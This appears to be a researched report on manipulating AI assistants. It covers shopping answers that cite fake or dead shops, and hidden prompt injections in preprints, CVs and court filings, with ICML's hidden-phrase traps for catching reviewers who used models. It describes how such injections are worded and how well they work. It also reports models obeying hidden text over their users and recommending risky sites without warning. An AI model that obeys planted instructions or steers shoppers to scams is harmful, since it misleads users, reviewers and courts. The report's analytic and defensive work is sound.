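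The large studies by Ahrefs and Seer avoid most of this random error, but both companies sell search tools or advice. Ahrefs has a reason to show that assistants can be influenced, and Seer can sell its clients a replacement for the tactic it says is failing. These interests don't make the figures wrong. O'Donnell helped to show that exact rankings are unstable, and that finding is more credible because it goes against the interest of his company, which tracks brands in AI answers. A brand's rate of appearance over hundreds of answers may still be worth measuring, even if its rank in a single answer isn't.

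In Ahrefs' experiment with an invented brand, Gemini and Google's AI Mode at first doubted that the brand was legitimate and then accepted false stories about it, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. The most persuasive story was written as an investigation that debunked some obvious inventions and then added its own. The brand had no history, customers or press coverage to contradict the stories, so a few false articles about an established company might not have the same effect.

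### Risky shops in shopping answers

In September 2026, Podqi, a company that protects brands against counterfeits, worked with Gauge, which analyses AI search, to test whether assistants send shoppers to bad websites. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity five shopping questions about each of 151 brands, repeated the test over several days, and collected 2,265 answers from each assistant. Clubic's *Chatbots IA* reports that they then checked all 4,437 websites cited, including their redirects, security certificates and whether their prices made sense.

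Perplexity included at least one risky site in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. Of the answers with a risky site, 57% presented it as a place to buy, 34% listed it without comment and 9% gave a warning. ChatGPT gave a warning in 24% of its answers with a risky site, and Perplexity in 2%. One of ChatGPT's warnings, about copies of Birkenstock sandals, cited a dead website whose address suggested a Birkenstock sale.

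Podqi flagged 718 domains as "risky", of which 351 were suspected fakes and 367 were dead, according to unwire.hk's *AI 購物搜尋推薦假網店 研究發現有問題網站比例近一成* (2026). A dead site can't currently take anyone's money, though someone else could register its address and open a fake shop there. Headlines such as *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* therefore claim more than the figures support. The domain counts also don't show whether suspected fakes accounted for most of the risky answers or a minority.

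Podqi sells protection against fake shops, so it has a commercial interest in the result. It may have raised the rates by including streetwear labels that counterfeiters often copy and by writing the questions itself instead of sampling real conversations. Clubic reports that one AI model classified the websites in the first round of tests and a different one in the second. The comparison between assistants still has some value because all three got the same questions. Podqi couldn't explain the gap between them. One possible explanation is that Perplexity cites more sites in each answer. If each cited site had a 1% chance of being risky, an answer with 15 sites would contain a risky one about 14% of the time, and an answer with four sites about 4% of the time.

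The audit also doesn't show that anyone wrote these shops for machines. Nobody is optimising the dead websites, and counterfeiters had reasons to put a famous brand in a web address and copy its pages long before chatbots, since this also attracts people using ordinary search engines. The same uncertainty applies to a case from June 2026, when the scam-checking service Ask Silver found ChatGPT recommending copies of the website of Russell & Bromley, a shoe retailer that had ceased to trade independently. Android Authority's *ChatGPT was caught recommending fake scam stores* reports that researchers suspect "AI poisoning", but a convincing copy might have been enough once the original website was gone.

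The questions explain part of the result. Asking for a brand's regional websites produced a risky site in 16% of answers, compared with 6% for asking where to buy. The regional question was one in five of those asked but produced over a third of the risky answers. About 40 of the affected brands had no local shop, so the correct answer was that there was none. In such cases, a fake site with the country's name in its address may be the only one that seems to match, as in a data void. Assistants could avoid some of these errors by being readier to say that a shop doesn't exist, but they would need to do so without denying the existence of real small shops.

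Shoppers who asked where to buy saw fewer risky sites, but only one in 82 such answers included a warning. The problem was about half as common for large brands as for small ones. Podqi flagged 718 risky domains but only about 610 answers containing one, so a typical domain must have appeared only once or twice. Blocking each bad site after someone reports it would therefore probably achieve little.

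Daily Pakistan's *Online Shopping through ChatGPT could lead Users to Scam Websites, study warns* reports that OpenAI said it was strengthening its safeguards, and Google said Gemini gives links so people can check its answers. According to ID.nl's *Slecht winkeladvies door ChatGPT en Gemini*, Perplexity told reporters that it compares well with its competitors but isn't faultless. Google's answer is weakest here, because shoppers reach the fake shop by following the link. Podqi advises shoppers to find local shops through the brand's main website.

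### What consumer law covers

Cloned shops are fraud in any country, but the people behind them are hard to catch. Whether the other cases are illegal depends on laws that legislators mostly wrote with human readers in mind.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against practices that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The memory button seems to fit this description, because its label mentions only a summary and misleads the person who clicks about what else the button does. Self-ranking lists are a harder case. An FTC rule in force since October 2024 forbids a business from misrepresenting a site it controls as a source of independent reviews of products that include its own. A company that publishes a list on its own branded blog might not be presenting it as independent. Publishing the same list on an unbranded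 site that the company secretly runs would be a much clearer violation, and companies would be tempted to do this if assistants began to discount self-rankings.

EU law sets stricter requirements for the list itself. A ranking that names competitors can count as comparative advertising, which must objectively compare relevant, verifiable features. This rule also protects business customers, the main buyers of software like Shopify's. Advertising law can also cover text that only machines read. In 2013, in a dispute between two makers of sorting machines, the EU's Court of Justice held that keywords in a web page's code, invisible to visitors, could be advertising when they used a competitor's names to influence search results. That reasoning would need only a small extension to cover instructions for an AI assistant.

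In a simpler tactic described by L'ADN, marketers plant recommendations in Reddit comments, which assistants may read even after users have voted them down as spam. The FTC rule and the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive both forbid fake consumer reviews, and the directive also bans traders from posing as consumers.

China's Advertising Law has the strictest rule on wording, forbidding terms such as "best" in advertisements. A self-ranking list that counted as an advertisement could break that rule even if the product deserved first place. China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law, as revised from October 2025, bans false or misleading promotion, as well as helping another business with it by organising fake transactions or reviews. The ban on helping can apply to an agency that posts large numbers of reviews from invented customers for a client, whether they are meant for shoppers or their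 AI assistants.

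## Hidden text in papers, job applications and court filings

Researchers want a conference to accept their paper, job applicants want an interview, and litigants want a ruling in their favour. A person is supposed to judge each of these documents, but may use a language model for some of the reading, sometimes against the rules. A writer who suspects this can hide an instruction to the model in the document. Organisers have also begun to hide text in documents to find out who used a model to read them.

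### Eighteen manuscripts

In peer review, other researchers assess a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *Positive review only* reported that 17 preprints (papers posted online before peer review) contained requests for AI tools to review them favourably, hidden in white text or tiny type. All 17 were on the preprint site arXiv, and most were in computer science.

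The psychologist Zhicheng Lin searched the site for phrases typical of such requests and brought the count to 18. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) sorts the requests by their instructions to the model.

| Request | Papers |
|---|---|
| Write a positive review, in some cases without mentioning any negatives | 10 |
| Recommend acceptance, for reasons the text supplied | 3 |
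| Both of these | 2 |
| Follow an outline of strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention | 3 |

Seven of the papers used identical wording, and Lin suggests that the requests spread by copying. That is likely, but a search for known phrases also finds copies more easily than original wording. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*, the idea may have come from a November 2024 social media post by Jonathan Lorraine, a research scientist at Nvidia, who suggested it to authors receiving harsh reviews from language models.

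The journal Nature also found 18 such preprints, with authors from 44 institutions in 11 countries. Nikkei Asia had counted 14 institutions in eight countries, but it counted only the lead authors' institutions.

An associate professor at KAIST, a South Korean university, told Nikkei Asia that the request in a paper they had co-written was inappropriate, and that they would withdraw the paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). KAIST said it hadn't known about the requests and didn't tolerate them, and that it would set guidelines for the use of AI. A professor at Waseda University in Japan, who had also co-written one of the papers, defended the practice as "a counter against 'lazy reviewers' who use AI".

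Lin found no examples on four other preprint sites or in published papers. But authors can add a request for the reviewers and delete it before they post the paper publicly, so the 18 manuscripts that still contained the text don't show how many authors removed it.

### What a request does to a review

The largest effect Lin cites is from a December 2024 study, where hidden text raised the average score of AI-written reviews from 5.34 to 7.99. The study tested only models released before 2025, so the effect may be larger or smaller with newer ones. The hidden text specified which strengths to stress and which weaknesses to play down, so it was more like the detailed outlines in three of the manuscripts than the one-line requests in most of them.

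In *Publish to Perish*, Collu and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with a request like those found in the preprints. They added the request to two papers that a leading conference had rejected, and asked GPT-4o for five reviews of each. The average ratings were 8.7 and 8, but GPT-4o still listed weaknesses as well as strengths. The high ratings alone don't show that the request worked, because a model may rate weak papers highly without it.

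The reviewer's own prompt matters too. In Lin's tests, hidden requests had no effect when the reviewer explicitly asked the model for criticism.

*Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) describes these earlier tests as small or manual and reports a more systematic one. A single fixed request raised AI reviewers' scores, but a request worked more reliably when the attacker refined it over many rounds using scores from a stand-in reviewer. Feedback also helped in product ranking, where tree search beat single attempts by the same model.

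A higher score from one AI reviewer doesn't guarantee acceptance. Suppose a paper has four reviewers, one of them pastes it into a chatbot, and the hidden text raises that review's score by 2.65 points, as in the 2024 study. The paper's average rises by about 0.66, which helps only if it was already close to the acceptance threshold. If each reviewer has a 10% chance of using a chatbot like this, about 34% of papers will have at least one such reviewer. Adding hidden text therefore takes an author little effort but usually has no effect. If the conference has a fixed number of places, though, each paper accepted because of hidden text takes a place from another author's paper.

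### What the conferences forbid

ICML responded to the discoveries in a 2025 statement that the programmer Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. The organisers classed a hidden request for a favourable review as scientific misconduct, even though the conference had forbidden reviewers to use language models. They compared the request to offering a reviewer a bribe, which is wrong even if the reviewer isn't allowed to take it. They accepted hidden text that only detects whether a reviewer used a model.

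ICML's current *Peer-review Ethics* rules forbid authors from attempting prompt injection. If one of an author's papers contains an injection, the organisers can reject all of that author's submissions, whether or not every co-author knew about it. Co-authors therefore have a strong reason to check the file before submission, but they can also be punished for something they couldn't see.

NeurIPS (2026), another large machine-learning conference, also prohibits prompt injection and forbids reviewers to share papers with language models it hasn't approved. A third conference, ICLR, lets reviewers use models if they disclose it and take responsibility for the output. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence now gives every paper an AI-written review alongside the human ones. A hidden request in a paper submitted there is therefore certain to reach a model, but Lin notes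 that the AI-written reviews carry no scores.

Journals also disagree about whether reviewers may use AI. Lin cites a survey of 100 leading medical journals in which 46% prohibited it, 32% allowed limited use and 22% gave no guidance. An author often can't know whether a reviewer who uses a chatbot is breaking a rule.

### Traps set by the organisers

For its 2026 conference, ICML let reviewers choose between two policies. One banned all use of language models, and the other allowed reviewers to use them to understand papers and polish their writing. No reviewer who strongly preferred the second policy was assigned to the first. The organisers then hid text in every submission to catch reviewers who broke the ban (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*).

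The organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each paper. They hid text in the paper instructing any model that read it to include both phrases in its review. A reviewer might use one of them by chance, but is very unlikely to use both. If an honest review contained ten phrases from the dictionary, the chance that they included both of the paper's phrases would be about 1 in 320 million. The organisers put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 1 in 10,000. They also checked each flagged review by hand, in case the reviewer was only reporting the hidden text.

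The trap caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use a model. Of these reviewers, 398 were reviewing as a condition of submitting their own papers, and ICML rejected those 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions. It also removed the 51 reviewers who had used a model for more than half of their reviews. Agarwal and colleagues stress that they weren't judging the quality of the flagged reviews.

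The 795 reviews were about 1% of the total, but that figure understates how often reviewers broke the ban. The total includes reviews under the permissive policy, which couldn't count as violations. The method also misses anyone who found the hidden text, rewrote the model's output or used a model that ignored the instruction. The trap was public knowledge for almost the whole review period, so it mostly caught careless people.

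ICML's tests shortly before the submission deadline also provide newer evidence on whether models obey hidden text. Most of the leading models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. However, the instruction asked only for two harmless phrases. A model could add those and still refuse to praise a bad paper, so the figure doesn't measure how often authors who cheat would succeed.

NeurIPS also hid text in its 2026 submissions, which caused more confusion. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, saw the text because he sometimes converts papers to Word documents. He initially rejected the paper because he thought its authors had added the text, but withdrew his objection when he found similar text in a second paper, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). The organisers told reviewers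 who contacted them not to penalise the papers, but other reviewers may have rejected papers without asking.

This kind of trap may stop working, because it relies on the same weakness as the cheating. A model trained to ignore hidden requests for praise, as in *SafeReview*, would probably also ignore the organisers' phrases. Conferences would then be safer from dishonest authors but less able to catch reviewers who delegate their reviews to a model.

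### Whether authors can claim the same defence

Some authors say that their hidden requests were traps too. They argue that a reviewer who reads the paper never sees the request, so it affects only people who break the rules. Timothée Poisot, a biologist at the University of Montreal, called the hidden requests "brilliant" and said that reviewers who use AI aren't playing fair, Smithsonian magazine reports. He had once received a review that still contained a chatbot's offer of a revised version "with improved clarity and structure".

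Lin answers that a real trap would use a neutral instruction, or one that made the review obviously wrong, such as telling the model to discuss a different paper. The requests in the 18 manuscripts all benefited their authors. They would also make poor traps, since a favourable review looks much the same whether a model or an impressed colleague wrote it, and an author who received one would have no reason to report it.

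The wording therefore counts heavily against the defence, although it can't prve what each author intended. Lin thinks some may have copied the text naively, and classes the practice as a "questionable research practice", which is less serious than fabricating data. An author who wanted only to stop AI reviews could have hidden a request for the model to decline the review. But ICML's 2026 rules may forbid that too, since it would still be an attempt to manipulate the model.

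The organisers' traps are easier to defend because they don't affect the paper's score and because ICML's reviewers had agreed to the ban, but they still have critics. Auer told The Transmitter that he opposes banning AI in review, and he has written that such traps treat reviewers as suspects. Sara Atito of the University of Surrey, who found the text in all four papers she reviewed, said that the traps won't solve peer review's larger problems. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, said that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" because they were tired of pasted reviews. Shah has a stake in the method, though, and the people who complain on social media aren't a representative sample.

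### Job applications

Job applicants used white text before researchers did. Lin says they started after a demonstration in March 2023 showed that hidden text on a web page could mislead Microsoft's Bing. *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* (Walsh, 2026) describes a May 2026 study that found hidden prompts in about 1% of 196,682 CVs. This is better evidence of how common the practice is than the manuscripts provide, because the researchers knew how many documents they had searched. The rate may be different for other jobs or in other countries.

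Counting CVs that contain hidden text can't show whether the text gets anyone an interview. The text can work only if the employer uses a language model, the model receives the text and obeys it, and nobody notices it before the interview. Software that converts a CV to plain text can also reveal the hidden text, as Auer's conversion did. A proper test would run pairs of CVs, identical except for the hidden text, through the systems employers use and compare how many of each kind are accepted. In the product-ranking experiments, hidden commands helped on a weaker model, while GPT-5 and Claude resisted most manipulation, so the effect of hidden text in CVs probably also depends on the model.

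An applicant may gain more from the visible text of a CV than from hidden text. Xu, Li and Jiang found that language models favour CVs they wrote themselves, though Żatuchin found hardly any such self-preference with product descriptions. If CVs do differ from product descriptions in this way, an applicant who wants to benefit has to guess which model the employer uses.

Suppose 100 equally qualified people apply for a job and the employer's model shortlists ten. Half the applicants wrote their CVs with the same model, which makes them one and a half times as likely to be shortlisted as the others. On average, the shortlist will contain six of them and four of the others. The employer loses nothing, because the candidates are equally good, but an applicant who wrote their own CV has an 8% chance instead of 10%. If the model's preference also ranks weaker candidates above stronger ones, the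 employer loses too. A scan for hidden text would not detect this, because nobody has hidden anything or lied.

### White text in a Connecticut court

In October 2025, Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, sued the New York Bariatric Group in Connecticut, alleging privacy violations and discrimination. On July 24, 2026, he filed a motion for a default judgment with instructions in tiny white text at the top and bottom for any AI model to agree with the filing and treat an earlier ruling against him as an error. Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026), written by the lawyer who drew attention to the case, reports that a second filing that day contained a shorter version. Koebler downloaded the filings from the court's website and confirmed that the text was there (*Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, 2026).

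Judge Walter Spader noticed odd white space in the filings. On July 31 the court warned Elliott about concealed text and called a hearing. He hid more messages in later filings, including a greeting that said he hoped nobody could see it. Elliott told the court that he was auditing its AI systems and that the later messages were a joke.

*Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) reports that the court found Elliott had repeatedly hidden text in his filings and didn't believe his explanation. The court also found that the text hadn't affected any ruling, because it doesn't use AI to review filings. Spader had read the motion on paper and denied it. He punished the attempt itself, comparing it to a secret message to the court that the other side can't answer. Elliott must now file on paper and in person, but his case continues. The decision didn't settle whether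 his claims against the company are true, and there is no evidence that any lawyer's AI tool followed the instruction.

Elliott's defence has the same flaw as the researchers'. He told Koebler that if the court didn't use AI, nobody would find the text, and if it did, the AI would read the text and so confirm its use. But if a model had followed the hidden text and the court had granted his motion, he couldn't have known whether he had won on the merits. A neutral instruction to include an unusual phrase would have been a better test, though probably still improper in a court filing.

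Koebler's outlet, 404 Media, also gave the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a ruling. According to The Insider's Russian-language report *Житель Коннектикута (США) спрятал в судебных документах невидимые инструкции для ИИ*, ChatGPT opposed the motion and, when asked about hidden instructions, replied that it had noticed and ignored them. This was a single trial with no comparison to the motion without the hidden text. ChatGPT's answer to a leading question is also weak evidence of what influenced its ruling.

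Courts elsewhere do use AI on filings. In May 2026, a labour court in Parauapebas, Brazil, found that two lawyers had hidden an instruction telling its AI system not to challenge their documents. The system flagged the text before its language model processed it, and the court fined the lawyers 10% of the amount in dispute, about $16,000, according to Mondaq's *The Court Prompt Injection Was The Harmless One*. Elliott's penalty was much lighter, but he had no legal training and the AI system he targeted didn't exist.

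Lawyers' own tools may be easier to mislead. Mondaq also describes a December 2025 test in which security researchers hid text in a document and gave it to Vincent, a widely used AI legal assistant. When the user asked for quotations from the document, Vincent displayed a fake login page. The company has since fixed the flaw, but the test shows that hidden text can harm a reader who only wanted a summary.

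### Looking for what nobody noticed

Several of these discoveries depended largely on luck. A judge happened to notice some white space, and authors left requests in public files. People who hide text more carefully are less likely to be discovered, so the known cases may be unrepresentative as well as incomplete. Even a long list of cases wouldn't give a rate, since nobody knows how many filings or submissions had no hidden text.

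Conferences could measure how often submissions contain hidden text, because they hold every submission, including the versions that authors later clean up. *Hey, Neurips and ICML. Time to do some scraping of your submissions*, a blog post on a Columbia University site, urges them to do so. A search for known phrases would miss new ones, but Lin recommends a test that doesn't depend on wording. A program extracts the text from the file, then makes an image of each page and reads the text in the image. Words that appear only in the text extracted from the file are probably invisible to a person.

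Someone would still have to read what the program found, since some hidden text is harmless and some now comes from the organisers themselves. The test would also miss faint text that a machine can still read. The Insider reports that Elliott made a similar point about his penalty. White text disappears when he prints a filing, but pale grey text could remain on the page and become machine-readable again when the court scans it.
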